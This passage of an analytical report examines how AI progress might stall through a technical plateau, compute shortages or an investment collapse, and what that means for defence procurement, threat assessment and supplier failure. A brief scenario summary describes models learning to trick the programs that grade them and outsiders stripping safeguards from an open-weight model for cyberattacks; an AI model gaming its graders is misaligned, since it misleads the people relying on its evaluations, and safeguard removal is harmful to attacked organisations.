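In the storyline above, a Chinese developer matches the best American models in early 2028 if it keeps up the old pace, and perhaps a year later at half that pace. A threat assessment written in 2027 should then treat any advantage based on better general-purpose models as temporary and estimate when it will end. Equipment due to enter service in 2032 should not depend on such an advantage.

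Armed groups and criminals could follow soon afterwards by using open-weight models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights within two weeks. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it probably the best open-weight model. A developer that had caught up with the frontier might be less willing to release its weights, and a very large model needs expensive computers to run. But if nothing better appears for several years, people will have time to shrink the best open models until they run on ordinary machines.

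*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, explores this danger in its "Plateau" scenario. Developers run out of good data, models learn to trick the programs that grade them, and improvement has largely stopped by late 2026, a date that real progress has already disproved. Defence analysts conclude that AI will not give either the United States or China a decisive military edge. The scenario has two endings. In one, a last enormous training run brings only modest gains, and AI settles into everyday use. In the other, the run succeeds, and within four months another company has released an open-weight model almost as good. Outsiders strip out its safeguards, hackers use it to overwhelm small companies and local governments, and NATO has to start running its cyber defence centre around the clock.

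"Slow Burn" is more optimistic about cyber defence. AI-enabled attacks are common in 2030, but defenders use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses and to write software with fewer of them. A stall should favour this outcome over time, because attackers stop getting better models while defenders keep fixing the weaknesses that current models can find. The first year or two after parity would be much more dangerous, especially for suppliers and town councils that are slow to fix weaknesses, and armed forces depend on both.

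Once everyone has similar models, a military advantage has to come from something else. One source is data that an opponent cannot get. A navy with decades of labelled sonar recordings could train a better mine detector than a rival starting from the same general model. The Government Office for Science expects control of good data to become an important source of power by 2040. The second source is production, since thousands of drones with adequate software are more useful than dozens. The third is integration, which means connecting models to sensors, weapons and the people who use them. All of these take years to build, so a ministry that waits for evidence of a stall will start too late.

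In "Slow Burn", developers compete increasingly on price and on putting AI into products, which suits China's existing strategy, its energy capacity and its already strong manufacturing. The United States still has a narrow lead in 2030, but the office thinks slower progress could make China more likely to overtake it eventually. The factories that make cheap civilian robots could also make military drones, and a stall would give China time to use them that way.

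Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones over the past year, and Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many claims about China's other AI advantages confuse ambitions with achievements, or resources with useful capabilities. Qian dismisses several of these advantages because they contribute little to progress at the frontier, but that reason carries less weight in a stall, when countries no longer compete at the frontier. The warning about resources still applies, because a country can have plenty of factories and electricity and still fail to turn them into drones that work with its artillery. Threat assessments should therefore count what Chinese forces have fielded and exercised with.

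### Carchidi's advice to the Pentagon

In a 2023 article in The National Interest, Vincent Carchidi wrote that generative AI was quickly approaching the limits of machine learning while taking a disproportionate share of AI funding. As a hedge against a technical ceiling, Carchidi wanted the Pentagon to support alternatives, including causal AI, which is meant to represent cause and effect, and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

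The limits have turned out to be much further away than that article suggested. In the three years since, the best models' time horizon has grown from minutes to a working week. Carchidi said that an AI winter was not certain, and did not recommend that defence ministries abandon mainstream AI. A ministry that had done so in 2023 would have made a serious mistake.

The case for combining approaches has held up better. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress in coding to conventional software around the neural network, such as programs that run its code and verify the results, and calls this a vindication of neurosymbolic AI. This stretches the term, because letting a neural network test its own program is very different from building logic into how it reasons. The companies that train the largest models also added these tools without encouragement from the Pentagon.

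A small research programme on alternatives is still worth its cost, because it would be useful if the mainstream approach failed. "Slow Burn" suggests that fundamentally new designs would then be necessary, and companies under pressure to sell their existing products may be reluctant to look for them. But new methods can take decades to become useful, as neural networks did, so such a programme could not supply a weapon that needs its software in 2032.

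Carchidi's second recommendation, that the Pentagon tie each AI purchase to what future wars would require, would have helped the navy more. Carchidi observed that the Pentagon tended to buy AI systems, such as sea-surveillance drones and software to fly uncrewed combat aircraft, on the assumption that the technology would keep improving. Applying the recommendation to the minehunters means asking whether the uncrewed boats would be worth having if their software never improved. If not, the navy should keep its crewed ships until the new boats have cleared a real minefield.

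## Slower growth in computing power

AI progress could slow because developers cannot get more compute fast enough, even though it would still help. This differs from a technical ceiling, where developers could buy far more compute and gain little from it. Investors might withdraw their money, or a war might cut off the supply of chips, but growth in compute could slow without either, because factories, power stations and data centres take years to build.

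### What limits the supply

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, made one to two million H100s in 2024. The H100 was then Nvidia's main AI chip, and analysts still measure computing power in H100s. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a $300 billion investment in computing power might need tens of millions of chips or more. TSMC can upgrade its existing factories, but most of the machines this requires come from the Dutch firm ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them.

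AI chips also need fast memory. To produce each token, or piece of its answer, a model's chip has to read the model's parameters and a record of the text so far from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could produce if all of those sold by the end of 2025 ran one large open-weight model. The total was 20 billion a second with short requests, but only 500 million with requests as long as those of an agent deep in a programming task. Memory limits such long jobs more than computing power does. This constraint is easing, though. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times over the past year, against 2.6 times for raw computing power.

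Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build.

Residents can delay a project too. 404 Media's *The AI Compute Crunch Is Here (and It's Affecting the Entire Economy)* reports that demand for compute is affecting electricity prices, and people who blame a data centre for their bills have a good reason to oppose the next one. Federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Edelman and Ho expected the political climate of 2025 to make these reviews less of an obstacle, but a political shift could reverse that well before a power plant opens.

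### Why bigger projects take longer

Edelman and Ho argue that these delays get longer as developers grow. They estimate that lead time, the wait between planning a project and using the result, rises with the amount invested.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
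| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Long lead times slow growth because investors don't pay for everything at once. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide about the next. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, and the lead times add up. In 2025 OpenAI had a stock of compute worth more than $15 billion, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would own or rent a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Edelman and Ho's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

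This argument is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size. Edelman and Ho mostly use a year per tenfold increase, but in one place they give eight months and accept that it could be four. Companies can also speed up construction, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the more usual one to two years. And investors have not waited for results as long as the argument requires. By November 2026, OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling every year and Anthropic's was quadrupling.

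An earlier warning of a slowdown proved wrong. In 2022 CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, thought it almost certain that compute could not keep growing at the previous decade's rate, and suggested that the slowdown might already have begun. It argued that training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion between the processors training them. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model from 2012, which works out at about 5.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is only slightly slower.

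All three obstacles were real, but developers had enough money and engineering skill to overcome them. CSET had advised governments to focus on attracting researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. A defence ministry that put off buying compute because of this advice would have faced much higher prices later.

### Growth in 2026

Growth in AI chip sales has slowed since 2023 but remains extremely fast. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips, the rate was about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

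The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than this because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and kept quadrupling each year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

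For computing power to keep quadrupling after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Without that speed-up, it still does not expect progress to stop. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would grow for years and each new generation would be better than the last.

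Signs of strain may appear earlier at large sites. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But Epoch AI also forecasts, in a projection reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, that no data centre will clearly surpass the current leader, Colossus 2, until the second half of 2027, with a return to the trend by early 2028. A pause until then is therefore expected, but a record still unbroken in the middle of 2028 would be a useful sign of a slowdown.

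### From compute to capability

How much would slower growth in compute slow AI itself? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give an unusually definite answer. Their model consists of two equations. The first is

$$Y = F(AC)$$

where *Y* is the 50% time horizon and *C* is the compute used in training. *A* measures the quality of the algorithms, so if better methods make the same training run worth twice as much compute, *A* has doubled. *F* is some function, initially unknown, that turns this effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

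$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *E* is the compute researchers use for experiments. A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as algorithms improve.

The growth rate of *A* is its rate of change divided by *A*, so by the second equation it is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at a constant value only when *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, which happens when algorithms grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute.

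The first equation implies that the horizon's growth rate is the growth rate of training compute plus that of algorithms, multiplied by a number that can be called γ. This is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments keep their shares of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate *g*, and the result is

$$\text{growth rate of the time horizon} = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

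Both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Because this growth is exponential, compute that used to quadruple every year would only double, and the horizon would take twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β in a rough calculation. With those values, ten times the compute makes the horizon nearly eight times as long. Larger training runs account for a factor of 2.8, and better algorithms found through larger experiments account for another factor of 2.7. In this model, researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so those algorithms can't make up for part of a compute shortage, which CSET had hoped they would.

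Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that the developer trained with much the same methods, so differences within a family should reflect compute alone. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, all with the same slope. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and otherwise inferred horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

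A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families and benchmarks, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened at the top, probably in part because Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of text, which wastes some of a large model's compute. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues call the results consistent with their theory but not decisive. Both families date from 2024, before developers relied so heavily on reasoning training.

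The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. Under these plans, compute grows at close to its usual rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than the 2029 date given by simply extending the old trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models would have more progress left to make when the slowdown began and would make more of it at the slower pace.

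### A worked example

If the best model has a horizon of 12 hours, as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February 2026, the horizon has to grow 14-fold to reach a working month of 167 hours. That is 3.8 doublings, which would take about 27 months at the average pace since 2019 of seven months per doubling. If the growth rate of compute halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the total rises to about 53 months.

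The horizon is now about 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach 167 hours in only about two doublings, or seven months. A slowdown that began today would extend this to 15 months.

Requiring higher reliability makes a much bigger difference. Metavert reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. If the same ratio applies to today's best models, their 80% horizon is about seven hours. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, but extending the same curve gives a rough estimate.

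| Success rate | Horizon now | Doublings to reach 167 hours | Wait at the present pace | Wait if compute growth halves now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 2.1 | 7 months | 15 months |
| 80% | 7 hours | 4.5 | 16 months | 33 months |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 10.3 | 3 years | 6 years |

The last row is the most relevant to weapons but also the least certain, because a small error in the slope of the curve would change it a lot. Even so, requiring an agent to work for a month with almost no risk of failure is a far more demanding standard than the one the headline figure measures.

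Halving is also a fairly severe assumption. If the leading developers could no longer increase their share and their compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the doubling time in the model would rise from 3.6 months to about 5.4. The horizon would still grow more than fourfold in a year.

### How far to trust the model

The dates in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast are already outdated. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months from then, models would have reached a working week around the start of 2028, and the forecast put that milestone two years later. Models reached it in November 2026. METR had changed its tasks by then, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of three years.

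Chip sales seem to contradict the model as well. If they were the right measure of compute, the fall from sixfold growth to 2.5-fold should have cut the time horizon's growth rate by about half. Instead, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 131 days since 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

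But world chip sales are the wrong measure, because they include chips used to answer customers' questions, choose advertisements and recommend videos. The model's input is the compute one developer uses for training and experiments. The closest available figures, OpenAI's total computing power and the size of frontier training runs, have kept growing four- or fivefold a year. So growth in the relevant compute has not slowed, and the fall in chip sales growth is weak evidence about whether such a slowdown would matter.

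This does not explain the acceleration, because steady growth in compute should have produced steady growth in the horizon. METR's assessment of Anthropic attributed most of the recent speed-up there to AI helping with research, which Whitfill and colleagues had deliberately left out. Their main model treats experimental compute as the only limit on new ideas. Globaia notes that Whitfill later co-wrote the Anthropic assessment with three others.

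An appendix to the 2025 paper also accounts for the contribution of human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute cuts the growth rate of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, if compute only doubled each year instead of quadrupling, effective research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year for AI researchers to make up the difference.

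That is less absurd than it would have been in 2025. Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure from a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. However, these are informal self-reports, and METR put the overall speed-up at only about two times. AI agents also run on chips, so in a shortage developers could run fewer agents as well as fewer experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls limited compute the best objection to the idea that AI could keep improving itself ever faster without new hardware.

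The model could instead underestimate the delay from a slowdown if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results was real and extra compute brings smaller gains as models grow. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay to week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. The proportional rule is a sensible middle case for planning, provided it is applied to the current pace and not to the calendar dates in the 2025 paper.

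### A storyline for planners

In this scenario, progress continues at its present pace through 2027. The data centres due to overtake Colossus 2 at the end of that year are then delayed because their power plants are late and two counties have refused permits. TSMC is selling every chip it can make. From January 2028, the leading developers' compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling.

By then the best models have a 50% horizon of about 490 hours, or three working months. Over the next two years the horizon grows tenfold, instead of the hundredfold it would have grown without the shortage. The shortage does not delay month-long tasks at 50% reliability, because models passed that point in the summer of 2027. It delays them by three or four months at 80% reliability and, on the rough estimate above, by two years at 99%, from January 2030 to January 2032.

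The navy that scrapped its minehunters was counting on those last two years. Its supplier had planned for agents to write and test the control software for the uncrewed boats with very little supervision, starting in 2030, so that the boats could enter service in 2032. The agents of 2030 are extremely good, but engineers still have to check their work, and the supplier has not hired enough engineers. The shortage of computing power most affects how reliably agents do long unsupervised work, so a ministry should first check which of its plans depend on such work. The cheapest precaution is to keep enough people to check what the agents produce.

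### Competing for chips and power

Existing military uses of AI would continue, because delays to new data centres would not stop current ones from planning logistics or translating intercepted messages. Newer chips and more efficient models would probably make both tasks cheaper. Armed forces would find it harder to expand their use of AI, because they would be bidding against companies for the same computing power.

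Computing power was already in short supply in 2026. By May, the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30% that year. Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Demand for AI output appeared to be growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply it only 3.4-fold, although Epoch AI stresses how uncertain this comparison is. If these trends continue, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and customers who can't afford them to switch to smaller ones.

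The sums are large even for defence ministries, which are richer than most customers. Giving 10,000 staff officers the $2,400 a day that OpenAI's median researcher uses would cost about $6 billion over 250 working days. A 30% price rise would add $1.8 billion, and defence budgets rarely have that much to spare mid-year. A ministry has to ask a parliament for more money, whereas commercial developers can raise it when their sales grow.

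Secrecy makes shortages worse for armed forces. A company that needs more capacity for a month can rent it almost anywhere, but a ministry generally can't put classified work on whatever machines are free. It needs its own secure sites or secure sections of a supplier's, and Edelman and Ho's lead times apply to those too. If a ministry decided during a crisis to build a $3 billion data centre, it would wait one to two years for it, and the crisis might be over by then.

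The US government can also use the Defense Production Act to require companies to fill defence orders before commercial ones. This helps if the Pentagon needs a modest number of chips quickly, but using it on a large scale would take compute from the developers whose models the Pentagon wants to use, and so slow the development of those models further. Smaller allies that rent compute from American companies have no such power, and might have to wait behind both the Pentagon and the companies' own researchers. They would be better protected if they reserved capacity in advance, with a contractual right to more in an emergency, though they would pay for machines that sometimes stood idle.

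Analysts assessing threats would have to identify which input had run short. A technical ceiling would stop leaders and followers at about the same level, but a shortage of compute might affect them very differently. A follower that needs a $3 billion data centre faces a shorter wait than a leader that needs new chip factories, so it can catch up if it can buy the chips. Delays in building power plants in the United States would favour China, which has plenty of electricity. A worldwide shortage of advanced chips probably would not, since China already has far fewer of them than the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

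## A collapse in AI investment

Delays in building power stations and chip factories would stop developers from spending money as fast as they want to. Developers could also run out of money if investors and lenders decided that AI would never earn enough. The leading companies could not then afford larger experiments, even if those experiments would still produce better models.

In November 2026, some investors thought a collapse in AI investment was starting. In the week ending on the 20th, the Nasdaq, the American exchange where many large technology companies trade, fell 10%, and the companies listed on it lost more than $4 trillion in value. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) argues that the fall reflects doubts about how companies pay for AI, and that the technology can thrive even if many of the firms financing it falter.

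### How a loss of confidence would spread

Developers have to commit to computing power a year or two before they know how much of it they can sell. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finance chief warning that very small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes over that time. For example, revenue that grows by 10% a month is almost ten times as large after two years, but at 8% a month it is only about six times as large. A company that leased enough capacity for 10% growth but grew at 8% would be paying for over 50% more than it could sell.

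Revenue could disappoint even while models kept improving. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes several ways the market could develop. In one, cheaper competitors copy each new model so quickly that the leaders have little reason to pay to develop the next one. In another, most customers settle for "good enough" models with about 80% of the frontier's performance at 10% of the price, which leaves a small market for the best ones. CNAS thinks a market with a handful of strong competitors is more likely than a monopoly or a free-for-all, and that would be better for the leaders' profits.

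Once lenders doubted the revenue, they would charge more or refuse to lend. Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* describes a possible cycle in which companies postpone data centres, chipmakers and energy firms lose orders, and their lower revenue limits investment further. Nvidia has also put money into OpenAI in deals tied to purchases of Nvidia's chips, so a bad year for Nvidia could mean less money for its customers.

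A developer with less compute than it had planned for would have to choose between serving customers and training its next model. It would probably cut training, because customers bring in revenue. The next model would then arrive late or improve only a little, which would give customers another reason to use a cheap one. Developers without a rich parent company would be the first to fail or sell themselves.

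### The borrowing

The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, used to pay for AI out of their profits. Croucher reports that the European Central Bank found most American hyperscalers now spend more cash than they take in. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice last year's amount. It puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

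The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place is increasingly likely to spread. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some private credit funds have already become more selective about data centres. The Bank found that recent falls in share prices had done little damage to other markets, and it did not forecast a crash.

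Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traced how the borrowing works at Anthropic. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion from investors, buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The investors provide the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. If Anthropic stopped paying, the chip firm Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom would then cover any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. A further $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centres, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

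Broadcom's protection did not cover the last $4.5 billion that investors lent for the racks, which pays 8.5% interest. The largest protected portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75%. If Anthropic's lease payments had also needed to cover 8.5% interest on the $24 billion, they would have risen by $660 million a year, or about 1.4% of the revenue Anthropic was earning by May. A higher interest rate alone would therefore probably not have stopped the project, although a refusal to lend would have.

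Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the smaller cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, called capital the main bottleneck. Both could be right, since few companies have a guarantor like Google or Broadcom. Broadcom and its partners want to extend their arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts of computing systems through 2028, roughly twenty times the first deal. A guarantor can absorb one customer's default, but its guarantees would be weaker if several customers defaulted together, because it would have to sell used racks while many others were selling theirs.

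### The case against a collapse

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, far faster than lenders could have assumed when they arranged most of this debt. The European Central Bank accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept up with expectations so far. Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the year before, is weaker evidence because it measures what companies spend on AI rather than what they earn from it. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to judge.

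Falling costs help too. At the past pace of algorithmic progress, a developer can serve the same customers with about a third of the chips a year later, and its competitors can do the same. CNAS cites an estimate that open-weight models have about 30% of the market and cost roughly 90% less to use than closed equivalents. Cheap models bring in customers who could not otherwise afford AI, but they also make it harder to recover the cost of a frontier training run.

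The best evidence against an imminent collapse is that AI companies still raised enormous sums during a week in November when investors were marking them down. Anthropic raised $91 billion in its stock market debut on the Thursday of that week, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). SpaceX also borrowed $32 billion that week for access to chips.

### What would have to fail for research to slow

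Existing chips keep running when share prices fall. Croucher cites as a precedent the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, which ended in many bankruptcies, though demand eventually caught up with the networks. AI chips would be less useful after a crash than cables were because they lose their value much faster, as Bego (2026) points out in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*. The machines in a data centre that sat idle for five years would be obsolete.

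Research would slow only if compute growth slowed at the leading developers, which have some room to protect it. If OpenAI and Anthropic now hold about a quarter of the world's AI compute, then even after chip sales stopped they could in principle keep growing by renting machines that other companies no longer wanted. At their recent pace, though, taking over every other AI chip in the world would sustain that growth for only one more year. After that they would have to rely on better methods, which in Whitfill and colleagues' model would come more and more slowly without extra compute for experiments.

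Data centres take so long to build that those already funded would keep opening for a year or two after lenders stopped funding new ones. When lending resumed, the first new sites would take just as long to open. A two-year halt in lending would therefore cause a slowdown of roughly two years, but the slowdown would begin well after the crash and end well after the recovery, which makes it awkward to plan for. Chips complicate this timing because developers buy them later than the building, and a crash in between could leave a building with no chips to put in it.

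A ministry that watched share prices would both raise the alarm and relax too early. Croucher suggests watching spending plans, free cash flow and the extra interest that lenders demand from hyperscalers. Cancelled data centre orders would be an even better indicator, because they show how much compute will be missing two years later.

### The correction of 2028

"Slow Burn", the British government scenario in which AI progress slows from 2028, includes a fall in the AI market that year. One possible financial sequence for planning begins in spring 2028, when two leading developers report that revenue is growing at half the rate their leases were based on, because customers are moving routine work to cheap models. In May lenders refuse to fund the next round of data centres. One developer misses its lease payments that autumn, and its guarantor takes over the server racks.

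Data centres already under construction open on schedule until late 2029. Models keep improving, though more slowly because of the scenario's other causes, and officials in several ministries conclude that the crash hardly mattered. After that, new sites stop opening. Lenders return in mid-2030, but the first data centres they fund do not open until late 2031, a few months before the navy's uncrewed minehunters are due to enter service.

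### When the navy's supplier fails

Suppose the developer that missed its payments was the navy's supplier. Headquarters rents the developer's model to plan maintenance and summarise intelligence, and the minehunter contractor uses it to write and check control software.

The service would probably not shut down immediately. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue is worth more running than closed, so its creditors would look for a buyer. The main danger for the navy is cost-cutting by the new owners. A secure version built for one medium-sized navy earns very little, and they might drop it in their first month.

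The contract may not prevent that, because American bankruptcy law generally lets a failed company abandon contracts it has not finished performing. A customer with a licence and its own copy of the software can often keep using it. The navy has no copy because it bought access over a network, so it would probably have to seek compensation alongside other creditors.

A better contract would have required the developer to leave a copy of the model's weights with a trusted third party, who would hand them over if the developer failed. Few developers would agree to this for a customer as small as the navy, though they might for the Pentagon, because the weights are among the most valuable things they own. Even then, the weights are useless without the right chips, the software that runs them and people who understand both.

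Hosting is complicated because different companies own the equipment and the buildings. In Anthropic's arrangements, one company owns the racks, others own the buildings, and the cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic. Each has its own creditors, and a navy whose only contract is with the developer has no claim on the machines. The Dutch defence ministry announced in April 2026 that it would build its own cloud for classified data. That would protect the hosting, but the ministry would still need the right to install a model there.

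A failing supplier's staff could leave within weeks. A few engineers with security clearances keep the secure version working, and solvent rivals would want to hire them. Bego expects a crash to help armed forces recruit AI specialists, but a ministry that takes six months to fill a post would miss these engineers. Paying them to stay while the ministry found a new supplier would cost far less than training replacements.

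The US government can block foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds, but it would act in American interests, and an allied navy would have no say in the decision. Chips are bulky and fairly easy to trace, but a copy of a model's weights is much harder to track. An adversary who obtained a copy could test it in private until it found sonar images or reports that the model reliably got wrong. The navy would then have to treat the model as compromised, even if none of the navy's own secrets had leaked.

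The navy would lose little capability by moving to another model, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and a NATO navy may refuse to use them, but American and French companies also release some. Testing would be the bigger problem. Engineers would have to check every procedure and piece of software built around the old model against the new one, which could take most of a year for minehunting. The navy's cheapest precaution is to install a second model on its own machines now and run its most important tasks on that model every few months.

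### Contractors and start-ups

In a November 2025 analysis in Nextgov, Vincent Carchidi made three predictions about how a burst AI bubble would affect defence. He first predicted that contractors would relabel AI products as "data analytics" or something similar, as businesses did after earlier disappointments. He noted that the new name would sometimes be more accurate. Relabelling seems likely if AI products disappoint their users, but less likely if only investors lose money, because people would still be using chatbots every day. It would do the most harm by hiding which systems depend on a failing developer. A ministry looking for those systems might overlook a "predictive analytics" package that contains the developer's model.

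Carchidi also expected contractors with less capital to concentrate on specific weaknesses of existing models, including problems that models have made little progress on and problems that they have solved 90% of the way. In one DARPA project, for example, the contractor RTX BBN combines a language model with formal logic so that it can explain regulations fluently without getting the rules wrong. This is a good prediction, partly because a slowdown makes such work more worthwhile. When models improve every few months, a contractor's fix may be obsolete before the ministry has bought it. If models stopped improving, software that helped the minehunters read cluttered seabeds would keep its value for years.

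The work still needs funding, and many of the firms best placed to do it are start-ups that depend on venture capital. Bego cites an estimate that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Much of their technology has little to do with giant data centres, so a firm that enables drones to recognise vehicles, for example, can continue its work without a better frontier model.

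Some defence start-ups can't carry on without their next round of funding. Worries about an AI bubble have so far sent some investors towards defence, so a mild correction could even help these firms. A deep one would probably hurt them, because funds that had lost heavily on AI would have less to invest. Some defence valuations may be inflated too. Carchidi reports that the head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall questioned whether real demand for military drones was as high as commonly believed. Ministries should find out which of their sole suppliers have less than a year's cash, since signing a new contract can easily take longer than that.

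### Whether the state would step in

Carchidi also predicted that governments would take over basic research. They could afford to, because a university group testing an unfashionable idea costs little. Sustaining frontier development would cost far more. Nvidia's chief executive has put the cost of one gigawatt of AI capacity at up to $50 billion, so a government would need about that much every year to have a single developer add one gigawatt annually. Bego judges the military market far too small to make up for lost commercial investment.

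The United States could pay to rescue a developer if it considered the company too important to fail. Bego thinks competition with China could lead it to take that view, and developers already present their work as a national cause. CNAS sees the greatest danger in a monopoly, where society would depend so heavily on one company that the government could hardly discipline it. A rescue would face strong opposition. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* compares the boom to the American housing bubble of twenty years ago, and in November voters backed many local measures against data centres. Large defence contracts and loan guarantees would be easier to justify than an open rescue, and would probably go to the developers that already work with the Pentagon.

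A crash could also squeeze the defence budget. By some estimates, investment in AI added almost two percentage points to American growth in 2025. Without it, tax revenue would fall just when companies were asking for help. But governments might pay less interest on their debts, since the Bank of England suspects that AI borrowing is pushing up interest rates for everyone.

China depends less on private investors. Its government supplied about $56 billion of the estimated $98 billion invested in AI there in 2025. That total is modest by American standards. Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs stack $71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days* describes one American developer obtaining more in two months than the Chinese government supplied in the year. State money is steadier, though, and Bego expects China's makers of cheap open models to be among the main winners from a crash.

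European governments have less to lose from a crash, but they also have less money to spend. The EU attracted 6% of the world's venture investment in AI in 2025, compared with 75% for American companies, and it has no hyperscaler of its own. Its best opportunity might be to buy computing power and hire engineers cheaply after a crash, but it would have to act before the chips became outdated. The Gulf states could use their large sovereign wealth funds to buy whole companies, but Bego warns that the war in Iran has put their long-term commitment to AI in doubt.

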